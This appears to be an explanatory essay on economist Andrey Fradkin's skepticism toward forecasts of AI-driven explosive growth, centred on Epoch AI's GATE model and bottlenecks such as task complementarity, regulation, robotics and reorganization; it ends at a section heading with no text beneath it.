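# Andrey Fradkin on claims that AI will cause explosive economic growth

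## Who Fradkin is and what the growth claims say

Andrey Fradkin is an economist who studies digital markets and artificial intelligence. He is a tenured associate professor of marketing at Boston University, on leave to work on the economics of AI at Amazon, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Andrey Fradkin*. Since late 2024 he has also hosted a podcast, *Justified Posteriors*, with Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman University. They discuss research on the economics of AI and often return to the claim that AI will soon make the world economy grow many times faster than it has in modern times. Fradkin expects very powerful AI but doubts that it will raise output that fast.

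His own research is mostly about particular markets. He worked as a data scientist at Airbnb while finishing his doctorate at Stanford, and Boston University's *Andrey Fradkin* page lists papers on Airbnb's reviews and its effect on hotels, a merger between digital platforms, Amazon's search rankings, and how people look for jobs. Several of these papers are based on field experiments. Forecasting the growth of whole economies is closer to Benzell's work than to his.

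One recent paper bears on the growth question. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied what businesses pay for language models, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models. The price of models that led the field in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Yet when one provider cut its price for a model by 10%, use of that model through that provider rose by only a little more than 10%, so spending barely changed. These day-to-day responses don't show what firms will do once they have had years to rebuild their work around cheap AI, and much of the argument over growth depends on that.

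### The podcast and the record it leaves

Krass writes in *Economics and AI Meet on 'Justified Posteriors' Podcast* that Fradkin and Benzell met at MIT about a decade ago. The first episode of their podcast discussed "Situational Awareness", a long essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the AI researcher and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. AGI means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Benzell told Krass that they focused the conversation on what they had learned from the essay and whether it had changed their beliefs.

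Fradkin described the podcast's format in a note to the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which ran it as *New AI and economics podcast*. The hosts state their priors, read a paper, discuss it and then update their beliefs. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

Benzell and Fradkin, the hosts of *Justified Posteriors*, often put numbers on their beliefs, so a listener can check what Fradkin thought at a given date and how much a paper changed his mind. In the show notes for an episode on AI in hiring, he went from 20% to 75% on one claim for call centers, but only from 1% to 5% for job interviews in general, with the explanation "we need to reorganize all of hiring first". The odds rose twelvefold for call centers and about fivefold for job interviews in general,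 which is a real change of mind even though he still thought the second claim very unlikely. On whether AI would improve the matching of workers to jobs over the next five to ten years, he started at 55% and stayed there.

Benzell and Fradkin also keep a page of belief updates on the podcast's website. The record is imperfect because Benzell sometimes proposes a number and Fradkin merely agrees, and the transcripts occasionally attribute one host's words to the other.

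In Benzell and Fradkin (2025), *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode on a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, Fradkin described giving one lecture on AGI in a doctoral course on business topics. He had found no published papers on AGI in business or economics journals, since it had not happened yet. He assigned Aschenbrenner's essay, to give students the view from inside an AI company, and a classic economics paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg on what determines how quickly general-purpose technologies take off and how much people invest in them.

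### What counts as explosive growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Davidson (2021) writes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the world economy, which also gains from a growing population and from poorer countries catching up, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Explosive growth means growth many times faster than this, often 20% a year or more.

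| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

At 3% annual growth, the world economy might double three times in a person's lifetime, whereas at 20% it would do so within twelve years.

Writers use slightly different thresholds for explosive growth. Davidson uses 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether growth could speed up about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year. Others use that term more loosely, for AI whose effect on the economy would rival or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

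Fradkin treats much lower growth rates as remarkable. In *Basil Halperin*, he and Benzell interviewed an economist who studies transformative AI, and Fradkin asked him whether anyone ran a betting market on growth reaching 5% or 10% in a single year. Fradkin found it hard to imagine such growth without transformative AI. Benzell objected that he could imagine it, and Fradkin granted that he could too, but thought that growth that high and transformative AI would be highly correlated. So on his view, growth far below explosive rates could still be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy.

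### The feedback argument

The case for explosive growth starts from history. World economic growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this to a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who produced more output and ideas. The loop broke when richer societies began to have smaller families. Extra output could still buy machines and research, but it no longer led to more workers.

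AI could close the loop again, because a company can buy more computing power in a way that it cannot buy more people. The argument runs in four steps:

1. AI systems take over tasks that people used to do.
2. Output rises, because the supply of labor for those tasks is now as large as the computing power available to run the AI.
3. Firms and governments spend part of the extra output on more chips and on research into better hardware and software. This raises effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in hardware and algorithms.
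4. With more effective compute, developers train more capable systems, those systems take over more tasks, and the cycle begins again.

Epoch AI built its growth model, *GATE* (2025), around this chain. The model measures AI labor in "digital workers." The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to match one person's output.

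This kind of loop does not necessarily lead to explosive growth. Suppose each 10% gain in output funds improvements that add a further 5%, and that 5% leads to another 2.5%. The gains keep shrinking and total little more than 20%. If each 10% gain led to a further 11%, the gains would grow without limit. The outcome therefore depends on how much each round of investment adds to output, and researchers have reason to expect that amount to fall over time, since they tend to make the easier discoveries first.

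In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps other fields, and an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they fully automated software research and automated 5% of research elsewhere, and growth became infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, but the result suggests that a modest amount of automation outside software might be enough to start explosive growth.

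Explosive growth may not require automating research. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. This conclusion depends on the automation being complete. Automating research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone. Erdil and Besiroglu, who are sympathetic to the argument for explosive growth, weighed nine objections and found none decisive. They still thought high confidence in an explosion was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and inputs that are slow to build up, such as energy and land.

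### Why the last tasks matter

Economists usually study partial automation with a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Its main number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, and the scarce one limits output. In Benzell's example, one person in a barber's shop washes customers' hair before another cuts it, so a faster washer soon ends up waiting for the cutter.

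Take a product that needs two equally weighted tasks, design and assembly, with an elasticity of 0.5. Call the amount of design work *a* and the amount of assembly work *b*. Output is then

1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

With *a* and *b* both at 1, output is 1. If AI does ten times as much design while assembly stays the same, output rises only to 1.82. Even if AI does an unlimited amount of design, output can't rise above 2, because assembly is the bottleneck. But if machines raise both tasks tenfold, output also rises tenfold.

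The same formula gives the average speed of a journey. Speeding up only the first half of the distance can at most double the average speed, and doubling it would require the driver to cover that half instantly.

How hard the ceiling is depends on the elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually put it between 0.5 and 0.67. GATE uses 0.61, with 0.83 at the top of its range. In the two-task example, those values give the following results:

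| Elasticity | Output if design rises tenfold | Output if design is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 29 |

The choice of value hardly matters for a tenfold improvement, but for an unlimited one it changes the answer from a doubling to a 29-fold increase. Nobody knows the right value with much precision. Modelers take it largely from estimates of how easily capital and labor substitute for each other across whole economies, which is not quite the same as how easily one task substitutes for another.

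Output also depends on where people go when a machine takes over their task. Suppose the designer in the example switches to assembly and doubles the amount of assembly work. With unlimited design and an elasticity of 0.5, output then reaches 4 instead of 2. If the designer cannot switch, because the skills are too different or the job is in another city, output stays at 2.

Past experience with computers fits the view that tasks are complements. Jones points out that a desktop computer user today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he infers that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

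Epoch AI does not deny this. In its GATE model, tasks are always complements, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back output there too. The dispute is mostly about how long these bottlenecks will last. If AI can do the remaining tasks within a few years, each bottleneck will be short-lived, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth when automation advances fast enough. If a minority of tasks remains unautomated for decades, growth will be fairly ordinary even with extraordinary AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the gap between the two camps to this question.

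The resulting forecasts differ widely. In GATE's default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, within two years of the model's release. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates only modest gains in productivity and output over ten years. Fradkin has discussed both forecasts on the podcast and disagrees with both.

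## Epoch AI's GATE model and its forecast of 23% growth in 2027

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025 as a paper and an interactive website where anyone can change the assumptions and see the new results. Ege Erdil started the project, and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-author on the earlier review of explosive growth, coordinated it. Fradkin and Benzell discussed the model on their podcast that May and returned repeatedly to its default scenario of 23% growth in 2027. The model starts from a world economy of about $110 trillion a year, so 23% growth would add more than $25 trillion in a year, compared with a little over $3 trillion at the usual 3%.

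### How the model works

The first part of *GATE* turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. By default, research can make hardware at most 100,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, and software at most 10,000 times. Doubling the world's computing power in one year, also by default, costs ten times as much as doubling it gradually.

The second part calculates the share of tasks AI can do from effective compute. Epoch assumes that AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them, including physical work, once training compute reaches 10^36.5 operations. The largest training run at the start of the simulation, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 operations, so full automation needs some 60 billion times as much. The 10^36.5 threshold comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, which she based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch treats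 it as very uncertain and lets users choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Developers can also reduce the training compute needed by letting a trained system work longer on each problem, which by default has the same effect as up to about 300 times more training.

Between the start and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do follows a rough S-curve. It stays flat until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 operations, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and goes flat again at 100%. On the climb, the share is

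0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ *C* − 30.5) / 6

where *C* is training compute, adjusted for better software and longer running time. Each tenfold increase in *C* lets AI do another 15% of all tasks.

Running the AI also takes computing power. Epoch puts the amount needed to match one person's work for a year at 10^15 operations for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The 10^28 operations a year available at the start would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks, but only ten thousand on the hardest, even if AI could already do them.

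The third part is a fairly standard growth model. Output depends on capital and "effective labor," which combines the work of people and digital workers across all tasks. A single imaginary planner makes every decision for a typical household, dividing world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to achieve the best lifetime consumption. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold.

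These equations give a rough idea of what 23% growth requires. Suppose that digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks no longer hold anything back, and that the stock of buildings and ordinary machines stays the same. With GATE's default numbers, output then depends only on the share of tasks that AI does:

| Share of tasks AI does | Output if displaced workers move freely | Output if they cannot move |
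|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 38 | 9 |

Output would rise by 23% if AI went from doing 10% of tasks to doing about 21%, and if everyone it displaced moved immediately to the remaining tasks. Once the share of tasks AI can do has started to climb, a fivefold increase in effective compute is enough to raise it that much. If displaced workers couldn't move, AI would have to reach about 27% of tasks. A boom of this size therefore requires AI to take over roughly another tenth of the world's work, which includes farming, mining and cleaning, within a year.

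GATE assumes by default that displaced workers can move freely to other work. Fradkin didn't think this was a great assumption for the whole world, but he thought the alternative, that they stop working, was no better.

### One in a thousand

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin called growth on this scale "extraordinarily unlikely." Benzell suggested odds of one in a thousand, and Fradkin agreed that his own were "somewhere in that range." He had already seen the model's prediction, so this was not strictly a prior. He also said 27% instead of the model's 23%, as Benzell sometimes did, and they discussed their posteriors in terms of growth above 20%. The choice of threshold probably makes little difference at odds this low.

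His main reason was that adjustment frictions across the economy take time to overcome. GATE includes frictions in building up computing power and ordinary capital, such as a tenfold price for buying chips in a hurry, but firms in the model need no time to reorganize their work around AI.

Fradkin said that the paper should raise his estimate by "a tiny bit on a tiny bit." When Benzell joked that he had gone from one in a thousand to one in 999, Fradkin answered, "Something like that." Benzell, who had checked the forecast with a simple method of Daron Acemoglu's, was slightly less convinced than before.

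Neither host was pessimistic about the technology itself. Fradkin thought scaling alone had a high chance of producing very powerful AI, and he accepted that 20% growth was physically possible. But he could imagine such growth only in a "knife-edge" scenario, in which a superintelligent system persuades everyone to do everything at once and builds factories that run around the clock.

### An assumed curve and a built-in boom

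Fradkin first objected that Epoch had assumed the answer to the hardest question, which is how much work AI takes over for a given amount of effective compute. He called the shape of the curve relating the two "kind of made up." He would have preferred to skip much of the detail on chips and software and let investment buy effective compute directly. Benzell agreed and wanted that effort to go into modeling automation instead. He also said he had no idea where the 10% starting share came from.

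Epoch gives reasons for these numbers. The 10% matches both what the model implies from the share of world output that went to computing in the 2000s and an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how much automation changed work between 1987 and 2017. The starting point of the climb, 10^30.5, is roughly the level training compute would reach after another decade of growth at recent rates, and Epoch cites studies that expect substantial automation within that time. But it admits that the evidence for this part of the curve is weak.

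Fradkin then changed a setting called the "FLOP gap fraction," which determines how much of the distance between the first training run and full automation the climb takes up. When he lowered it from the default of 55% to 40%, the surge in output came in 2028 instead of 2027, and full automation came a bit later too. He said it was suspicious that the results depended so much on this setting, since nobody has any idea what the right value is.

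The test uses a gap of 40%, the lowest that Epoch AI permits, which means that AI takes over no new tasks until effective compute is about 40 times higher than in the default case. A one-year delay is small for a change that large, but even a small delay would make a forecast for 2027 wrong. Epoch AI lists this setting among the ones that matter most.

The hosts' next objection, that growth took off soon whatever they entered, seems more serious. Benzell set the requirement for full automation to the maximum of 10^41 operations and still got 10% world growth in 2030. Fradkin concluded that every version of the model gave extraordinary growth within two or three years, a slight overstatement, since Benzell's slowest case took about five. Still, a model that always produces a boom can't be evidence that a boom is likely, because the boom follows from its assumption that enough computing power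 will automate everything.

Users can relax this assumption with a setting that caps the share of tasks AI will ever be able to do. A low enough cap would end the boom early. In the simplified calculation above, a cap of 50% would leave output at 2.6 times its starting level, with no further gains from automation. However, Epoch reports that the path looks much the same as long as the cap is fairly high.

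Fradkin also thought that Epoch had not considered production carefully enough. He gave the example of the podcast's transcript. Software now produces most of it, but without the software the hosts probably wouldn't have had a transcript at all. Automating the task therefore gave them a minor addition to the podcast and freed almost none of their time. In GATE, by contrast, every automated task is work that the economy needs and that people would otherwise have to do.

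Fradkin asked Benzell whether the gains would be larger when AI took over the first 20% of tasks or when it went from 60% to 80%. Benzell expected larger gains later, because higher output pays for more investment. Fradkin did too, but because a firm gains most when AI can do every step of a process, which lets the firm expand the process without waiting for people. GATE's equations also produce larger gains later. In the simplified calculation, automating the first 20% of tasks adds about 45% to output, while going from 60% to 80% roughly triples it. But GATE has only one pool of tasks for the whole world, so it can't represent Fradkin's further point that AI might fully automate some production processes long before it can do every task in the economy.

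### Whether computing power is enough

Fradkin was willing to accept that the amounts of compute in GATE would be enough for full automation. He doubted that having the compute guaranteed full automation, or at least that it would come quickly. Researchers might not have found the right algorithm, or the right way to "un-hobble" an AI model. If AI systems could improve themselves, he thought, full automation would follow fairly soon. Otherwise it might take a long time, even with a great deal of compute.

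In GATE, the planner can buy better algorithms by spending more on software research, and each improvement counts as extra compute. The paper concedes that this combines advances that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities with advances that make new abilities possible. The model also leaves out the supply of training data, and the paper cites work suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. The default curve only starts to climb near the top of that range, although longer running time can make up part of the difference. These concessions support Fradkin's objection, but they don't show how long it would take to find the missing algorithm.

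The word "un-hobble" comes from Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024. To un-hobble a trained model is to remove limits that stop it from using what it has learned, for instance by giving it tools or more time to reason. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the essay commits him to a chain of dated forecasts. *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* describes the essay's technical premise as straight lines on graphs continuing until AI reaches AGI and then superintelligence. In a June 2024 interview, summarized on Metacast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) page, he discussed how scaling and unhobbling could lead to AGI in 2027.

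Fradkin thought the first part of GATE might be a formal version of the essay's reasoning about effective compute. He gave no probability for AGI when the essay came up in the GATE episode. Benzell recalled that after their 2024 episode on the essay, he had put the chance that existing architectures would be enough at about 50%. Fradkin replied that even if no new paradigm was needed, working out how to make models reason in the right way might take time.

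In his doctoral course, Fradkin had contrasted the essay with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper. He read the paper as suggesting that the world invests far too little in general-purpose technologies, because whoever develops one captures only a fraction of the benefits. Benzell was more worried about waste. If five leading labs race each other, they may all pay for much the same training, so he would have divided GATE's training figures by five. Fradkin guessed that underinvestment was the bigger effect.

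Both effects would slow the real economy relative to GATE's, where a planner never duplicates work and counts every benefit to society. Epoch offers an optional correction for underinvestment but none for duplicated training. At its default setting, the correction makes research spending look only an eighth as effective to the planner.

### The opposite complaint

Fradkin also thought that GATE was not optimistic enough in one respect. The model has enormous numbers of digital workers doing existing tasks, but they never invent anything outside AI. Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, stays constant. His example was a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to turn its heating and cooling on and off. The warehouse becomes more efficient without replacing any workers, and GATE leaves out that kind of gain.

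Epoch agrees that leaving out general technological progress could make its estimates too low. It did so partly because, with many plausible settings, including that progress would make growth accelerate without limit, and the model could not then be solved in the usual way. It is hard to correct GATE by simply lowering its estimates, because some of its omissions make them too high, others make them too low, and nobody has measured the net effect.

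For 2027, though, the inventions that GATE leaves out probably matter less than the delays it omits. New technologies take time to develop and spread, so most of their effect would come after that year.

### Epoch's reply and what Fradkin credited

Epoch AI had published much of its answer before the episode, in GATE's documentation. There it describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions and "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts." It also calls the quantitative predictions much less reliable than the general patterns, and warns that investment in the first years of a simulation can look quite different from investment today.

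According to Epoch's announcement of *GATE*, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI under the default settings, or nearly $20 trillion a year. That is roughly a hundred times Epoch's own estimate of actual spending on computing power in 2024, which was about $200 billion. The announcement names a second unrealistic assumption, that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots.

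The high spending probably explains much of why the boom comes so early. If recent trends continued, training compute would take about a decade to reach the level where the curve starts to climb. The planner gets there much faster by spending a hundred times as much and letting AI systems run for longer. Real companies have to persuade investors who don't know how automation will turn out, and they have spent nowhere near a fifth of world output.

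In its reply, Epoch concedes most of what Fradkin said about the 23% figure. The reply also means that his one-in-a-thousand odds were for a number Epoch had not put forward as its own forecast. In the announcement, Epoch does stand by a broader pattern, in which growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Fradkin's odds were only for 2027, so they are little guide to whether such growth might arrive later. He pointed out that plenty of people at Epoch expected something more like a 30-year takeoff, as he had heard on its podcast. He may have been thinking of its discussion of AGI timelines with Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on GATE.

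Fradkin still thought the model was worth having. He had expected it to be at least interesting, because he took the group seriously and thought it was useful to try putting effective compute into a model of the whole economy. Benzell was initially 90% confident that a model like this would be useful for planning, but concluded that it was not quite a practical tool yet. Fradkin valued it less for planning than for helping technologists and economists communicate, which he thought it did better than anything they had before. Technologists' assumptions and priorities are explicit in the model, so an economist can point to what is missing.

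## The bottlenecks Fradkin stresses

Most of the factors Fradkin says GATE omits concern how quickly the rest of the economy can respond to AI. He has much smaller doubts about the technology itself, and has since argued that some tests understate AI's abilities.

When Benzell and Fradkin interviewed Halperin in early 2026, Halperin based part of his forecast on a graph from METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time. Fradkin said the graph "drastically understates" that length, because testers often give the job to a single model as it comes, whereas people who need the job done combine several models and give them tools. He agreed with Halperin, though, that these tasks are unlike most work in the economy. In particular, we can learn little from them about robotics, which he thinks any transformative scenario will eventually need.

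In a June 2026 interview on *Justified Posteriors*, Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, recalled visiting an AI lab a couple of years earlier with Fradkin and a few other economists, where they discussed AI's short-run effect on productivity. Bryan said the economists accepted the lab's view of the technology but expected a productivity gain of 1% a year or less through 2030. Fradkin neither repeated the number nor disputed it.

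### Housing, medicine and permission

Some output is slow to expand for physical, legal or political reasons. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin began with the housing stock. AI might design an apartment building in seconds, but the developer would still need a site, a permit and a construction crew. He also asked whether researchers would still have to run clinical trials, and whether patients would let robots operate on them right away. He could imagine a world where all these problems were solved, but not within two years.

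These sectors are large enough to hold back overall growth. Suppose that industries making up 30% of output can't grow faster than 3% a year. For the whole economy to grow by 23%, the other 70% would have to grow by almost 32%.

Benzell thought clinical trials were irrelevant to a forecast about 2027. He said productivity would have to rise by about a quarter on average across the world, including among people who mine ore by hand in Africa or clean for a living in India. His objection makes the forecast look even less likely.

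Fradkin raised the two standard replies with Bryan. One is that if AI produces something as valuable as a cure for cancer, people will find a way to get it, as some rich people already do with unapproved treatments. The other is that a few places could let AI operate without restrictions and then out-produce everyone else. Bryan answered with the Covid-19 vaccine, which scientists had in January 2020. He blamed government for the whole delay after that, which is too strong, since testing the vaccine and building up production were also bottlenecks.

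Fradkin countered that technologies now spread faster. Smartphones spread very quickly, and parts of AI have spread faster still. He also cited Uber, which entered markets where it was banned and became so popular that politicians had to allow it. He was not sure the same would happen with self-driving cars by 2035.

Both of them could be right, because a person can start using a chatbot without the kind of permission a hospital would need to use a robot surgeon. How quickly people adopted smartphones is therefore weak evidence about how fast medicine or construction will change.

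### Building the robots

GATE treats all physical capital as the same, but Benzell pointed out that full automation would mean replacing nearly all of today's equipment with something different. Fradkin agreed that this could be very slow. Robots seem about as complex as cars, he said, and cars are hard to build in large numbers; the world still hasn't finished switching to electric ones.

The comparison probably exaggerates the delay. An electric car does much the same job as a gasoline car, so most owners wait until the old one wears out. A robot that can do an employee's job saves wages from its first day, so a company has a much stronger reason to buy early.

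The speed of production would then depend heavily on whether robots could help make more robots. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubles every year. If robots staff the factories and the mines that supply them, and the number doubles every three months, it takes two and a half years.

The software for controlling robots may arrive well before the robots do. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation, when the economy would need no workers, is 2040. So even Erdil puts more than a decade between the two, which is much closer to Fradkin's picture than to a boom in 2027.

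### The last step in a process

Fradkin thinks a firm gains most when AI can do every step of a process, because the steps are often complements. A simple example shows how uneven the gains can be.

Suppose an employee handles an order in ten steps of one hour each. If AI does one step instantly, the order takes nine hours, and the employee can handle 11% more orders. When AI takes over the ninth step, the time falls from two hours to one and the number of orders doubles. Once AI does the tenth, the number of orders no longer depends on the employee's time.

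Fradkin called these final steps "last-mile problems." They can be trivial in themselves. In a later episode, his example was a person who has to give the AI a bank account number.

However, a step that small may not remain a bottleneck for long, because the more of the process AI does, the more a company gains by removing the step. Industries in which AI takes over whole processes early could then grow very quickly.

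It is less clear whether the rest of the economy would follow, because an automated industry still needs customers and suppliers. Benzell thought the minority of tasks that are close complements would hold back the economy, even if most pairs of tasks were easy to substitute for each other. So he advised people using GATE to choose a low elasticity of substitution, and Fradkin agreed.

### Beaches and other fixed resources

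Fradkin said economists almost always tell AI researchers that AI is unlikely to increase the supply of some things, such as beachfront property. GATE does include a fixed resource, which could stand for land or energy, but in its equations the owners of that resource receive the same share of income however rich the world becomes. Fradkin thought scarce resources might instead "bind more and more" as everything else grew.

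The difference is small at first and then enormous. Suppose a fixed resource starts with 10% of income, and output starts at 1:

| Increase in everything else | Output if the resource's share stays at 10% | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 63 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 501 | 9.9 |

In the last column, a fixed resource keeps output from ever rising above 10. Such a limit would do little to stop one year of 23% growth, but it would end a long boom.

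Energy is a more convincing example of such a resource than beaches, because nearly every kind of production needs it. People who can't buy a house by the sea can spend the money on something else, and total output can grow without more coastline.

Fradkin doesn't seem to expect natural resources to stay scarce forever. Halperin had argued that they would be the only scarce thing left once machines did all the work. Fradkin replied that robots would be able to mine the moon "pretty efficiently," and that solar panels there could power reactors to make whatever materials people needed. Moon mining would not relieve a copper shortage in 2030, and Halperin thought much of the disagreement about resources came from people having different time frames in mind.

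### Reorganization and the J-curve

Even a company that can buy the AI and the machines has to change how it works. Fradkin cited the productivity J-curve, an idea from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. After a new technology arrives, organizations put a lot of effort into improving their processes, and official statistics mostly don't count that effort as investment. Measured productivity therefore lags at first and rises later.

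If a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year and assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, its measured output falls to 90 units. Once the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and the company makes 130 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 44%, although the real improvement is 30% overall.

In May 2025, Fradkin thought something like this might already be happening. Many organizations were trying to restructure, and the gains might show up in GDP five or ten years later.

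Bryan said such changes usually happen in four stages. First, individuals use a technology to do their existing tasks better, and then whole organizations do. In the third stage, an organization takes on new tasks that the technology has made worthwhile. The fourth and hardest stage involves new tasks that also require suppliers, regulators or other outsiders to change, as with self-driving taxis. Bryan had not come across any large, established organization that had reached the third stage for anything important.

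New competitors might not have to wait for old organizations to change. Fradkin thought that if the financial return to a degree fell drastically, college would survive only as a luxury or niche product, whether or not universities reformed. Bryan accepted that rivals could sometimes out-compete incumbents, but he didn't think Harvard's reputation would fade quickly, and nobody can out-compete a government in its own country.

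The J-curve argument makes a boom in 2027 less likely but is compatible with very fast growth in the 2030s, when years of hidden investment would start to produce returns at the same time. Benzell took it as another reason to expect the measured gains to come late.

The early part of a J-curve is hard to distinguish from a technology with only a small effect, because measured productivity rises little or not at all in either case. The difference appears only later, when the hidden investment either raises measured productivity or doesn't.

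Heavy spending on data centers doesn't settle the question, since it could be just as high if AI disappointed. Higher share prices might mean that investors see valuable reorganization that the statistics miss, or that they are too hopeful.

Fradkin thinks there would be signs before explosive growth arrived. He told Halperin he found it hard to imagine investors expecting 30% growth before other economic statistics pointed to it. One possible sign was construction of data centers and power plants worth 5% or 10% of GDP. Halperin put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in the previous year at about 1% of US GDP.

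### If machines can do everything

Most of these bottlenecks depend on machines being unable to do some of the work. If AI and robots could do every task, including research and building more robots, they could build houses, staff the robot factories and handle the last step in every process. New companies without employees would have no one to retrain.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, works out what would happen in that case in his paper "We Won't Be Missed." Fradkin heard him present it at a conference on transformative AI, then discussed it with Benzell in October 2025 in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Restrepo assumes that computing power, which in his model includes robots, can eventually do all valuable work and keeps growing without limit.

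He divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for output to keep growing, and accessory work, which is useful but doesn't have to increase. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some accessory work, such as performing music, because the computing power needed for it is worth more elsewhere. Fradkin disliked this use of "bottleneck" because most people at the conference used the word for the steps in an existing process that AI can't yet do.

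Once machines do all the bottleneck work, growth depends on how much output the economy reinvests in computing power. If a dollar's worth of computing power produces 60 cents of output a year, and the economy reinvests half of that, output grows by 30% a year, ignoring wear and tear. That is explosive growth by the usual definition, even though the growth rate stays constant. Using AI for research raises the growth rate in Restrepo's model by a constant factor, provided the research has diminishing returns.

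Benzell found this steadiness somewhat reassuring, but Fradkin didn't. He said nobody knows how much an AGI would choose to reinvest, and nothing in Benzell's argument ruled out an automated AI factory tripling itself in a week, though he wasn't forecasting that. A thousand robots that tripled every week would outnumber people within fifteen weeks, so some physical limit would soon have to slow their growth.

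Fradkin doesn't think people will remain essential to production, either. He said he would be shocked if they could add anything to a truly scalable process, such as an automated chip factory. Yet he thought it unlikely that wages would make up less than 1% of income a century after AGI, partly because customers may want some jobs done by people. In the conversation, he also gave about an 80% chance that average real wages would be higher by then than they are today, though the show notes call him "agnostic" on that question. These views are consistent if most of the work left for people is what Restrepo calls accessory, and they suggest that Fradkin sees his bottlenecks mainly as delays.

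The length of the delays depends partly on whether AI can speed up research, and the evidence is still mixed. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculates that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, although they seem to be getting stronger. Wu also allows that AI could get better at AI research without getting much better at other valuable work, which resembles Fradkin's complaint about software tests.

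Fradkin has questioned one of the more encouraging estimates for explosive growth. Halperin cited estimates that computer hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year while the number of people researching it has grown by about 8%. Research effort therefore has to grow only a fifth as fast as hardware improves, whereas for the economy as a whole it has to grow about three times as fast as productivity. Fradkin objected that hardware researchers did not achieve the 40% alone, since better design software and rising chip production also helped. Halperin agreed and said that accounting for help from other fields would make a singularity look less likely.

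Political limits may stay in place or even tighten as AI improves. Fradkin told Bryan it was obvious that governments would impose bans and regulations long before AI had its effects, since people already believed AI was causing mass unemployment. Bryan suggested that bans on robots could be one reason some economists forecast ordinary growth even in a scenario where cheap robots can do almost everything.

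## Economists' modest forecasts and what GDP measures

Economists who forecast modest growth do so for different reasons. Some expect AI to take over only a small part of the economy's work in the next decade. Others accept that AI and robots may soon be able to do nearly everything, but still expect growth of 2% or 3% a year. Fradkin questioned the second position in May 2026, when he and Benzell interviewed Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto. Their disagreement was largely about what GDP measures.

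### Acemoglu's estimate

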